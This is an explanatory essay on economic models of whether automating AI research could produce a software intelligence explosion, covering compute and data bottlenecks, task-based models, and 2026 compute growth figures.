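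His last reply is that there are many ways to improve AI, and only one of them has to avoid the compute bottleneck. Better scaffolding (the programs built around a model), for example, might need few large experiments. This would help a lot if one method could sustain progress indefinitely. But a method that needs little compute may also run out of improvements quickly, and the company would then have to rely on methods that need more chips.

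Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute (actual compute times the efficiency of the algorithms) by at least 100,000 in under a year, despite compute bottlenecks. He expects the bottleneck to matter little at first and perhaps a lot later. Multiplying labour by 10 raises research effort 2.8-fold if σ is 0.83 and 3.2-fold if σ is 1. Multiplying labour by 1,000 raises it 10-fold and 32-fold respectively.

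### Training time

A better training algorithm produces a better AI researcher only after someone has trained a model with it. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from a rough estimate that, in an explosion, software would have to double five times before the pace of progress doubled. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, training also has to take half as long. A company can use one more doubling of efficiency to do this, by training an equally capable model on half the compute. Doubling the pace then takes six software doublings instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer but doesn't stop.

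That calculation assumes training runs have been getting shorter all along. Davidson also modelled what happens if full automation arrives while they still take 100 days. In a middle case, where the pace of software progress doubles every three software doublings, software in the model goes to infinity in about 5 months without retraining and about 16 months with it, or 10 months with retraining if runs start at 30 days. With 100-day runs, he thinks an explosion is unlikely to finish in under 10 months.

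Some improvements, such as more efficient inference and better scaffolding, don't require training a new model, so the delay may be shorter than this. Training time mostly affects how fast an explosion would be. It would prevent one only if companies could not keep shortening their training runs, for example because they had no efficiency gains left to use for this.

### Data and scale

Cunningham and colleagues include data as a separate input to AI capabilities. If good data runs short, better algorithms add less to capabilities, and one of the three numbers in their condition falls. They also cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most software progress comes from better data, a possibility Epoch AI raised. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that filtering bad text out of a training set seems to be a one-time gain, while AI systems might be able to keep producing the tasks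 and examples used later in training.

Davidson disagrees that this would be fatal. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), he considers three kinds of shortage:

- **Quantity.** He isn't worried about this one. Software progress includes getting the same capabilities from less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in each experiment.
- **Quality.** Companies now improve their data largely by drawing on human experts and on things people have made, such as complex software. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to create better examples than any that exist, which is harder.
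- **Coverage.** AI systems understand today's methods from millions of articles, discussions and programs written by people. When they invent a new method, there is no such library, and they may understand their own invention less well than they understood the transformer.

Davidson expects the second and third problems to slow an explosion, though he would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long. He argues that they make every step harder by about the same proportion. If each step takes 50% longer than it otherwise would, each can still be shorter than the one before. In the equation, a constant proportional slowdown lowers δ but doesn't change r.

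This is correct if the handicap is constant, but a fairly small increase would change the result. With r at 1.2, as in the first example above, each doubling takes only 7% less time than the last. If the data handicap grew by more than about 7% with each doubling, progress would slow. Davidson suggests that AI could make better training examples by thinking for longer, but that uses chips. If each generation had to think much longer than the last to improve on its data, the handicap would grow. He also notes that data in many areas is already close to the level of the best humans. If progress hasn't slowed in those areas, the effect is probably small.

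He is more worried about algorithms that work only at large scale, which he counts as a compute problem. If holding training compute constant halved the pace of algorithmic progress, r would also halve, which he says could "very plausibly" block an explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version, in which capabilities equal training compute T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms help until A reaches T. After that, capabilities stay at T² until the company gets more chips. Cunningham and colleagues also argue that this limit may be less strict in practice. Researchers have looked for algorithms that suit large scales because compute was growing. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, and might find them.

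### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Forethought's simulation, which produced Davidson and Houlden's 60% and 20% probabilities, adds a limit on how good software can get. It needs four inputs:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First jump in the pace of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
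| Effect of more parallel labour on the pace, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last input, p, is λ multiplied by the weight on labour. It affects how quickly progress speeds up or slows down, while r determines which of the two happens.

The simulation assumes that software had been doubling every three months. This is faster than the six months in Eth and Davidson's estimate because the three-month figure includes gains in capability as well as efficiency. The first doubling takes three months divided by the first jump. The program then repeatedly doubles software, multiplies the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)), and subtracts a fixed amount from r, chosen so that r reaches zero at the limit. It does this for many random draws of the four inputs and counts how often several years of progress happen within one year.

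With every input at its median, software first doubles in about 11 days. The limit is 44 doublings away, so r falls by about 0.03 with each doubling and drops below 1 after eight. By then, nearly three months have passed and the pace is only 16% faster than just after the first jump. The pace returns to that earlier level after about five and a half months and keeps falling. Software doubles 26 times in the first year, which equals a little over three years of overall AI progress.

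This is much closer to a burst that fades than to a self-sustaining acceleration, because nearly all of the speed comes from the first jump. The feedback loop still keeps the pace from collapsing. If the AI workforce never grew after the jump, each doubling would take 19% longer than the last, and software would double only about 11 times in the year.

The more extreme results come from higher values of r. In this model, progress accelerates over the first 1 − 1/r of the distance to the limit, where r is the starting value. That is a sixth of the distance if r starts at 1.2 and almost three-quarters if it starts at 3.6. Ten years of progress in one generally requires both a high r and a distant limit.

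Every explosion in the simulation ends because the program lowers r until progress stops. Davidson and Houlden say that the steady decline in r they chose could be very wrong in either direction. Returns might fall sharply while software is still far from its limit, or they might hold up until software nearly reaches it.

The distance to the limit is also largely guesswork. They start with an AI researcher trained with about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years of learning, then ask how much more efficient than the brain a learning system could be. Their largest gain, up to 100,000-fold, comes from the Chinchilla scaling laws, which relate the best size for a language model to the amount of data it learns from. By that standard, the brain is far too large for the little data it receives. Tillman doubts this step, which, according to Forethought's summary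 of the podcast, implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years.

A shortage of experiments can never cap progress in this simulation, because σ is 1. Davidson thinks that value is probably a bit too high, and a small change has a large effect. After full automation multiplies cognitive labour by 900, the next doubling of labour raises research effort by 41% if σ is 1, but by only 14% if σ is 0.83, the bottom of the range he considers most likely. The lower σ would reduce an r of 1.2 to about 0.5, so progress would start slowing immediately after the first jump.

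At that σ, r would have to start above about 2.5 for progress to accelerate. Only about 18% of the simulation's draws are that high, while 58% are above 1. But the lower σ limits progress much less if better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that useful experiments need, and do so fast enough that experiments are no longer a fixed input.

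## Models in which research is made of many tasks

In the years before full automation, AI does some research tasks very well and others badly or not at all. A model that starts from full automation leaves out this period, so economists generally use a task model for it, in which research consists of many different tasks and AI takes them over one after another.

Many later papers build on *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 book chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones. The chapter first models the production of goods as a set of many tasks, then applies the same reasoning to research. Its examples of research tasks include typing papers, finding material in libraries, analysing data and solving mathematical problems. A machine can completely replace a person within any one task, but there is much less room for substitution between tasks, because a surplus of data analysis can't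 make up for a missing hypothesis. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is therefore below 1.

William Baumol described in 1967 what economists now call Baumol's cost disease. When a sector improves quickly, as farming has, its products become cheaper and it shrinks as a share of the economy, while sectors that improve slowly take up more of it. Growth comes to depend on what Aghion and colleagues call "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In research, that means the tasks people still have to do. Once machines are plentiful, these tasks determine how fast research advances, however good the machines get at the others.

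If AI takes over a batch of research tasks and then automates no more, research speeds up at first. But ideas keep getting harder to find, so the growth rate of technology gradually falls back to what growth in the number of researchers can support. Technology ends up more advanced than it would have been, but it doesn't keep growing faster. If AI instead takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, people can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. The number of researchers per task then grows exponentially, which is enough for steady growth even if the total number of researchers stays constant.

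Growth explodes in this model only if AI takes over every task and ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. Aghion and colleagues point out that AI might solve a problem with the researchers, but it wouldn't change which ideas are there to be found. AI has to take over every task because the model assumes that σ is below 1. They show that if σ were exactly 1, taking over a large enough share of the tasks could be enough.

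### Small gains for a long time, then very large ones

Suppose AI can do a share α of the tasks and supplies unlimited labour for them. Tadepalli proves that research effort can then be at most

(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the same people could manage alone. The arithmetic is easiest when σ is 0.5, because total research effort is then the harmonic mean of the work on each task (take one divided by each amount, average the results, and divide one by that average).

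In a simple example, a company has 100 researchers and 100 equally important tasks, with one person on each. AI takes over 50 of the tasks and does them almost instantly, so the company can put two people on each of the others. One divided by the amount of work is now close to zero for each task AI does and one-half for each of the rest. The average is one-quarter, and research effort is one divided by that average, so it has risen 4-fold. The same calculation gives a rise of about 1.2-fold if AI takes over only 10 tasks, and 100-fold if it takes over 90, because the company can then put ten people on each of the last ten.

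Amdahl's law gave only a 10-fold gain from automating nine-tenths of a project. The gain here is larger because people who used to do the automated tasks move to the ones that remain. That assumes any researcher can do any task, which seems generous. The gain also leaves out duplicated work, which the model accounts for in its next step. With λ at 0.6, as in the earlier examples, the ceilings on the pace of progress are then about 1.1, 2.3 and 16 times.

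If AI takes over another ten of the 100 tasks each year, the ceiling on research effort reaches 4 times its starting level after five years and 100 times after nine, then disappears in the tenth year. Gains can therefore stay small for a long time and still become very large near full automation, so a modest speed-up from half-automated research is weak evidence against a much bigger one later.

Sceptics can read the same sums differently, because the last tasks to be automated are probably the hardest and may not be automated on schedule. If automation stalled at 90% of tasks, research effort could still rise a great deal before levelling off. The resulting burst of progress might be very large, but it would fade as ideas got harder to find.

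Recent figures from Anthropic are consistent with either view. Chan and colleagues cite the company's report that the share of its research and development work done by AI with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. If α equalled that share and σ were 0.5, the ceiling on research effort would have risen only from 1.02 to 1.8 times. This estimate is rough because AI also helps people with much of the other 74%. Chan and colleagues think that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough, but say there is no good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will matter.

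Simulations of the whole economy show the same long wait. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy in which automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, economic growth in the model speeds up for decades but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, but even then the explosion comes only when the last human tasks disappear. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise says that the need to automate the vast majority of weak-link tasks "delays the large gains". The dates don't apply to AI research, which involves a much narrower set of tasks than the whole economy.

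### Tadepalli's two conditions

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones writes that how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, derives one condition for a software-only explosion from the share of tasks and another from AI's productivity at them.

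Tadepalli objects to the basic growth model because it treats all research labour as interchangeable. In that model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this as implausible as the idea that enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one. In his own model, a system that can't do a task contributes nothing to it, no matter how many copies a company runs.

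The number of human researchers and the stock of inference chips are both fixed. Progress follows the same equation as before, with λ for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find, but a higher level of technology A now has two separate effects:

- **Capability.** AI can do more of the tasks. The share that only people can do is A^(−μ), so a larger μ means that this share shrinks faster.
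- **Efficiency.** Each chip does more work on the tasks that AI can already do. The amount of work per chip is proportional to A^η.

Research effort then depends on both. The table shows research effort as a multiple of what the people could do alone, with σ set to 0.5. The left-hand column shows the AI labour that the chips supply, relative to the human workforce.

| AI labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
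|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the human workforce | 3.6 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 4.0 | 55 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 4.0 | 93 | 926 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |

If efficiency improves but capability stays at 90%, the company moves down the middle column. A hundred times as much AI labour raises research effort from 11 to 93, but no amount of AI labour can raise it above 100, because the last tenth of the work becomes the bottleneck. Even if capability keeps improving, the human share of the work may shrink too slowly. The ceiling then rises more slowly than research gets harder, and the growth rate falls.

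If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, the company moves along the top row. Going from 90% to 99% of tasks gains it practically nothing. It has ten workforces' worth of AI labour plus one of people, so it can't produce more than eleven workforces' worth of research however it divides them among the tasks. Extra capability only spreads the same chips over more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they add AI researchers without adding chips. A fixed population of researchers, human or artificial, can't keep up as ideas get harder to find.

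An explosion therefore requires λη > β and λμ > (1−σ)β. Tadepalli rewrites these as two rates of return, both of which must be above 1. Efficiency returns, λη/β, are the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. They correspond to r in the basic model, except that they measure how efficiently finished models run. Capability returns, λμ/((1−σ)β), are the number of times the ceiling doubles for the same doubling of effort. In the long run, only the lower of the two matters, so a capability return of 10 can't make up for an efficiency return of 0.9.

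In Tadepalli's model, an explosion doesn't require full automation. People always keep some share of the tasks, but better AI keeps shrinking that share, and it can shrink fast enough for progress to accelerate. This doesn't contradict Aghion and colleagues, who considered a share that stops shrinking. The model is useful to forecasters because they can try to measure the speed of automation now.

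### From task lengths to an automated share

Nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own work into 378 categories but published only aggregate figures, so Tadepalli can't use the categories. He uses task length as a substitute.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. Since 2023, the horizon of the leading models has doubled about every 131 days. To estimate the share of work that is automated from this horizon, Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. He also weights tasks by the hours they take, so a ten-hour task counts ten times as much as a one-hour task.

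The remaining question is how much research time goes into long tasks. Tadepalli assumes a Pareto distribution, in which each doubling of task length cuts the amount of work in longer tasks by the same proportion. He estimates the distribution's steepness, k, at 1.31 from the time people took on METR's tests. At that value, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work people still have to do.

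The horizon doubles about 2.8 times a year, but Tadepalli attributes only 46% of that to software, which leaves 1.3 doublings a year on a fixed stock of chips. With k at 1.31, the human share of the work halves about 1.7 times a year. With σ at 0.61, each halving doubles the ceiling on research effort about 2.6 times, so the ceiling doubles 4.3 times a year. Research labour has been doubling 1.24 times a year. Dividing 4.3 by 1.24 gives capability returns of about 3.5, or 3.45 in Tadepalli's more exact calculation.

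That looks comfortably above 1, but there are very few data on long tasks. Only 15 of the 96 tasks in his sample took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Research projects that take months are far outside this range. If he fits the distribution from one hour upwards instead of four, k falls to 0.52. Capability returns would then be about 1.4 with everything else unchanged, or about 0.5 if σ were also zero, the lowest value he considers.

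I would expect the first assumption to cause more trouble than the choice of k.

Tasks can be hard for reasons other than length. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people complete in hours or days. METR's tests are also scored automatically, have a clear scope and need little outside context, and METR says that real work differs in these respects. If 2% of research tasks stayed out of reach for reasons unrelated to length, however long time horizons became, research effort could still rise as much as 2,500-fold at a σ of 0.5. But it would have a ceiling, which would rule out an explosion in the strict sense.

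### The calibration

Efficiency is the tighter constraint. Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance has been falling. He gives half the weight to the falling price of running openly available models on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, and the other half to three estimates based on training. Together they imply that efficiency doubles 1.33 times a year. Dividing this by the 1.24 doublings of research labour gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

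To allow for uncertainty, he drew each input at random from a range 200,000 times and checked each time whether both returns were above 1. The last column below shows what share of the model's uncertainty about an explosion would disappear if that input were known exactly.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, doublings a year | 1.3 | 0.6–2.9 | 45% |
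| Research labour, doublings a year | 1.2 | 0.9–1.7 | 11% |
| Steepness of the task-length distribution, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 2% |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 2% |
| Software's share of time-horizon growth | 46% | 31–71% | 1% |
| Time horizon, doublings a year | 2.8 | 2.3–3.4 | Under 1% |

The 95% interval is 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns. Both conditions held in 49% of draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of draws.

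The 49% is the share of draws that pass, from ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different share. He warns that it is "not the probability of an SIE" (software intelligence explosion), and adds that such noisy historical data couldn't support a precise probability even if the model were exactly right. GovAI's summary of the paper calls an explosion "plausible but uncertain", and the figure doesn't support a much stronger claim.

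The 45% is more useful because it shows what to measure. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. The four estimates behind the baseline also differ widely. The price data alone would give efficiency returns of about 1.4, while one of the training estimates, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, would give about 0.1. Erdil's argument that many software gains need large scale therefore matters a great deal. If most of the measured gains would stop on a fixed stock of chips, the efficiency condition fails easily.

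Tadepalli removes the contribution of growing compute from capability progress, but does not similarly correct the price data on efficiency. A company with more training compute can train a small model for longer, or teach it from a larger one, and so provide the same performance more cheaply. Some of these savings may remain in the estimate even after the effect of hardware prices is removed. The estimated returns are 1.07, so even a small overestimate could mean the true value is below 1.

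### The chips that the model leaves out

Tadepalli models only inference compute, so his two conditions are about whether AI can supply enough research labour. Even if both hold, a lack of chips to train new models or run experiments could still prevent an explosion.

Aghion and colleagues argue more generally that even if a superintelligence made some tasks infinitely productive, output would still depend on any essential task that it could not improve much. They point out that computers became about a hundred billion times faster after the Second World War, while power stations, which face physical limits, improved only modestly. Running experiments on a fixed number of chips could also be an essential task that is hard to improve, unless better algorithms keep reducing the computing power each experiment needs.

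The low figure for σ in the table shows that substitution between research tasks has little effect on the results of this model. It doesn't settle the dispute over compute bottlenecks, which is about substitution between research labour and experiment compute, because the model doesn't include that kind of substitution. Nobody has estimated the σ that Tadepalli needs, so he takes 0.61 from an economic model by Epoch AI. The nearest direct evidence is in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, where Whitfill and Wu found that labour and compute were substitutes in one version of their analysis and complements in the other.

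Experiments enter the calibration indirectly. If past software progress depended on experiment compute as well as on people, research inputs grew faster than the number of researchers, so the same progress implies lower returns. Tadepalli uses one such estimate, 1.7 doublings a year, as the top of his range for growth in research inputs. At that value, efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.8.

The model could also understate the chance of an explosion because of two further omissions. It treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task, although some forecasters expect such judgement to drive much of the acceleration. It also can't represent what happens after full automation, when humans no longer do any tasks that could be a bottleneck.

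### Research as apple picking

Task models assume that each period of research needs the same mix of tasks, although a discovery only has to be made once and a second search of the same ground usually finds less. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. In their model, people can eventually reach all the apples, while AI agents pick faster but can reach only the low ones.

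If agents can reach a share h of the apples, the fraction left on the tree is

h · e^(−P−G) + (1−h) · e^(−P)

where P is the picking effort of people and G is that of agents. Suppose h is 40% and people do nothing. An agent effort of 2 picks about 35% of the apples. Doubling the effort picks only another 5%, and no amount of it can pick more than 40% in total. One agent may therefore be worth as much as one person, while two agents are worth much less than two people.

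A new generation of agents produces a jump in progress but doesn't permanently speed it up. After the jump, people go back to making progress at their old proportional rate. Cunningham and Shetty expect total progress to look smoother than this, partly because new models arrive so often and partly because human discoveries open up new work for agents.

Their evidence comes from early 2026, when they judged that agents could advance a well-studied optimisation problem by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work before getting stuck. In a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, a training method invented by people cut the time by 21%, while two contributions from AI systems saved about 1% each. These figures date quickly, because at the rate METR measured, time horizons would have grown about fourfold between March and December 2026.

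A feedback loop forms when the apples make the agents taller. Suppose agents gain 10 centimetres of reach, and the apples this exposes add another 12. The next round adds more than 14, and the process accelerates without human help. If the first 10 centimetres lead to only 8 more, the gains shrink each round and approach a total of 50 centimetres. The outcome depends on how densely the apples grow just above the agents' current reach. A sparse stretch would stop the agents, even with plenty of apples higher up, until people picked enough apples to help them past it.

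This is close to Tadepalli's capability condition, but Cunningham and Shetty have no counterpart to his efficiency condition because they assume that agents are plentiful. They also leave out the cost of experiments. Their model is most useful for the period when agents make real discoveries of their own but still can't replace the people they work with.

The easiest improvements to find may also be in the narrow abilities that improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues distinguish from the broad abilities that are useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. AI's ability to make AI more efficient could therefore improve faster and faster, while its ability to do most other work improved at an ordinary pace. In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill list this among several ways an acceleration could fade. They don't find the evidence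 for any of them overwhelming, and say that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

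## Models in which computing power grows too

AI companies keep buying chips, and AI may increasingly help to design, build and pay for them. How this affects software progress depends on whether the stock of chips grows at a steady rate or an increasing one.

### Research at the pace of chips

Suppose again that cognitive labour and experiment compute are complements, and that AI labour has become abundant. Research effort is then a constant multiple of experiment compute, K, so it has a ceiling if K is fixed but triples every year if K does.

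The growth rate of software is now proportional to K^λ · A^(−β). It stays constant when A^β rises exactly as fast as K^λ, so in the long run software doubles λ/β times, which is r again, for each doubling of compute. If compute triples every year, it doubles about 1.6 times a year. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, software then doubles 1.9 times a year, a 3.7-fold improvement. Multiplying this by the tripling of compute gives 11-fold annual growth in effective compute, which is very fast but still steady exponential growth.

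The invented example below shows how a company gets there. In it, software doubles 1.9 times a year until unlimited AI labour arrives at the start of year 1. With σ at 0.83, the pace immediately jumps eightfold and then starts to fall.

| Year after automation | Software doublings, compute fixed | Software doublings, compute tripling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
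| 4 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Growing compute makes little difference in the first year, because most of the progress comes from the jump. By the fifth year, software is improving more than three times as fast as it would with fixed compute. The value of σ determines the size of the jump but doesn't affect the pace at which progress finally settles.

Even steady progress is not guaranteed if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. If a company triples its research compute and its training compute together, it can run no more of these experiments than before. Research effort then stays constant and software progress slows, unless the company lets its largest runs grow more slowly or finds ways to use experiments that are smaller relative to those runs.

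### Why steady growth in compute is not enough

Growth in computing power does not necessarily make an explosion more likely than the fixed-compute models suggest, though people often argue that it must. Effective compute is hardware multiplied by software efficiency, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. Hardware that triples every year adds the same 1.6 doublings to effective compute each year. The combined growth rate can therefore keep rising only if software's growth rate keeps rising, and whether software can do that without help is the original question.

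More chips also improve software, because they allow more experiments, which find better algorithms. The sum of growth rates leaves this effect out, but adding it to the model changes the conclusion less than one might expect. In the basic model, where AI researchers run on the chips and experiments are never scarce, the growth rate of software still levels off if r is below 1, at r/(1−r) times the growth rate of compute.

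That level can be very high. If r is 0.8 and compute triples every year, software eventually doubles 6.3 times a year, an 81-fold improvement each year. Suppose the company starts at 1.3 doublings a year, the pace that tripling research effort each year would sustain at this r. It reaches about 4 doublings a year after three years and 5.5 after five. Progress would speed up for years without meeting the strict definition, and it would slow down if the supply of new chips stopped.

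Another objection is that larger experiments reveal algorithms that don't work at small scale. If these discoveries arrive gradually as compute grows, they raise the rate at which growth settles but don't make that rate rise forever. The objection is stronger if there is a threshold, for example if the first AI system able to do all AI research needs a larger training run than anyone can afford today. Growing compute would then make an explosion more likely by any given date, but it wouldn't change whether the loop accelerates once AI has taken over the research.

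A third reply is that better algorithms lead to more money and better factories, and so to more chips. This would work, but it abandons the assumption that compute grows steadily.

So the argument about steady growth is correct under the strict definition but nearly useless for predicting how fast AI will improve. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* supports this with recent trends. It measures AI research effort by multiplying training compute, algorithmic efficiency and inference compute, and projects a hundred-billion-fold increase at an average of just over tenfold a year. The growth rate rises to 75-fold a year if the measure also counts improvements made to models after their main training. This measure is generous, because it treats a model trained with ten times the compute as ten times the labour. Even if these estimates are heavily discounted, AI research effort would grow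 far faster than any human workforce, without a self-sustaining software loop.

### How compute growth could speed up

A self-sustaining software-biased explosion therefore needs compute growth that speeds up as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for this: progress accelerates if the strengths of several feedback loops add up to more than 1. These include the software loop and a loop in which better AI raises earnings, which pay for more training compute and data, which improve AI further. In another loop, the earnings pay for chips to run experiments and AI researchers.

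As an invented example, suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.7. If a 1% gain in capabilities raises earnings by 0.4%, and a 1% increase in training compute raises capabilities by 0.5%, then reinvesting earnings in training compute adds 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. If chips for research add another 0.15, the total is 1.05, which is above 1, so progress accelerates. This would be a software-biased explosion, because software supplies two-thirds of the strength but progress would fade without the rest. The condition for acceleration assumes that stocks of chips and data eventually grow in proportion to earnings, which a shortage of factories or power could prevent.

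Compute growth could speed up through AI-designed chips, AI-run chip production or reinvested earnings. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates the chance that the software, chip design and chip production loops would each accelerate if people didn't intervene.

| Loop | Typical delay | Chance of acceleration alone | Chance when combined with the loops above |
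|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | Almost none for some changes; about three months for a new training run | 50% | – |
| AI-designed chips | Many months | 65% | 75% |
| AI-run chip production | Years | 80% | 90% |
| Reinvested earnings | Short if chips are for sale; years if the world needs new factories | No estimate | No estimate |

The 65% comes from adjusting an estimate of r in several steps. Past progress in chip technology implies an r of about 5 for all research inputs combined. Counting only the 60% of those inputs that is human thinking reduces it to 3. Better chips also allow companies to train more capable models, which might double r to 6, and the growing difficulty of further improvements lowers it to around 4. A final, unquantified reduction accounts for physical limits that experts think are close. For chip production, if robots do all the work, twice as many robots can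 build twice as many robots and chips, so any improvement in the robots themselves pushes r above 1.

These are rough judgements from a self-described rough research note. Multiplying by 60% treats thinking and equipment as inputs with a σ of 1. If chip researchers need machine time and test wafers as badly as AI researchers may need experiments, σ would be below 1 and abundant thinking would achieve much less. That would weaken the case for AI-designed chips in the same way that a σ below 1 weakens the case for a software-only explosion.

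*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the loops together as a network in which research in one sector makes research in the others more productive. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. A small contribution from outside software can matter this much because the software loop is already close to the threshold.

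#### The time each loop takes

Ord calls the time a feedback loop takes to complete one cycle its generation time, and uses an old model by Solomonoff to show why it matters. In the model, AI researchers do the work behind Moore's law, and the first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed becomes infinite by the end of year four. Ord objects that factories can't produce new generations of chips arbitrarily quickly. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, growth can't reach infinity in finite time.

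The minimum time for one loop seems likely to be much longer for factories than for software. If a chip-production loop took two years, it would repeat five times in a decade, while a three-month software loop would repeat 40 times. The six-year simulation is also a continuous model, and Ord criticises such models because improvements in them feed back immediately.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, adds another delay, because a better chip design helps only with new chips, while a software improvement applies to every chip a company already owns. This delay matters less while the stock of chips is growing quickly. If the stock triples in a year, two-thirds of the chips are less than a year old. The delay would be much more serious if factories could not expand, since new designs would then spread only as fast as companies replaced old chips.

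A company whose AI sells well can avoid some of the delay by reinvesting its earnings in renting existing chips, but others would have used those chips. More money increases the world's total compute only as fast as factories and power stations can grow.

### Compute growth in 2026

The total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Sales of new chips are a better guide to future growth. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will gradually fall to 2.5-fold a year. The long-run pace of software progress in the first example would then be 1.6 doublings a year, not 1.9.

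These figures show no sign of the accelerating compute growth that a software-biased explosion requires, but they don't rule out a later acceleration. Growth is also uneven from quarter to quarter. The computing power of Google's TPU chips shipped through its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, while Nvidia, the largest chip designer, was between chip generations. Even if AI had already begun to improve chip design, a feedback loop that takes years would not be visible yet.

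Individual companies' computing power is growing faster than the world's supply. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. A company can outgrow total supply only by taking a larger share of it. If a company started with 10% of the world's chips, and its stock grew fourfold a year while the world's total grew 2.5-fold, it would own all of them in about five years.

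Growth in raw computing power also understates how quickly the supply of AI labour can grow. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing power grew 2.6-fold, because how well a chip runs a finished model depends on more than its raw speed. If experiments depend more on raw speed than running agents does, the supply of AI labour is growing faster than the capacity to run experiments, and any bottleneck in experiments will get tighter.

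Money and electricity are the most obvious limits. Epoch AI argues that scaling can continue only if the whole buildout accelerates, which would require dramatic economic changes because spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI's earlier *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted chips equal to 15 million of Nvidia's H100s, which would draw more than 10 gigawatts, not counting the rest of the data centre. Tripling that computing power four more times with no gain in energy efficiency would take the draw above 800 gigawatts, well over the average electricity use of the United States. New chips do more with each watt, which pushes the limit further away, but computing power can't keep tripling for long without a vast expansion of the power supply.

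Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. High demand gives companies the money and the motive to build more capacity, which strengthens the earnings loop. In the short run it also makes research more expensive, because companies can't use the same chips to run experiments and serve paying customers at the same time.

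### Broad automation as the source of chips and data

Erdil expects the missing compute and data to come from the wider economy. As AI takes over ordinary jobs, output rises, and some of the extra output pays for more chips. The AI systems doing those jobs also generate data that nobody could produce by thinking alone.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* attributes only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988 to research and development, and about half to workers having more and better equipment. American employers spend about 20 times as much on other labour as on research labour. A company with AI that could do any job would therefore earn the most by using it widely. Epoch AI calls the result a "general automation explosion" and thinks the economy might eventually grow ten times faster than today.

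The essay adds that research jobs are harder to automate than they look. An official list gives 14 tasks for medical scientists, and by the essay's count only six require nothing but abstract reasoning. The other eight include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. The essay argues that by the time AI could do the whole job, it could do most other jobs too.

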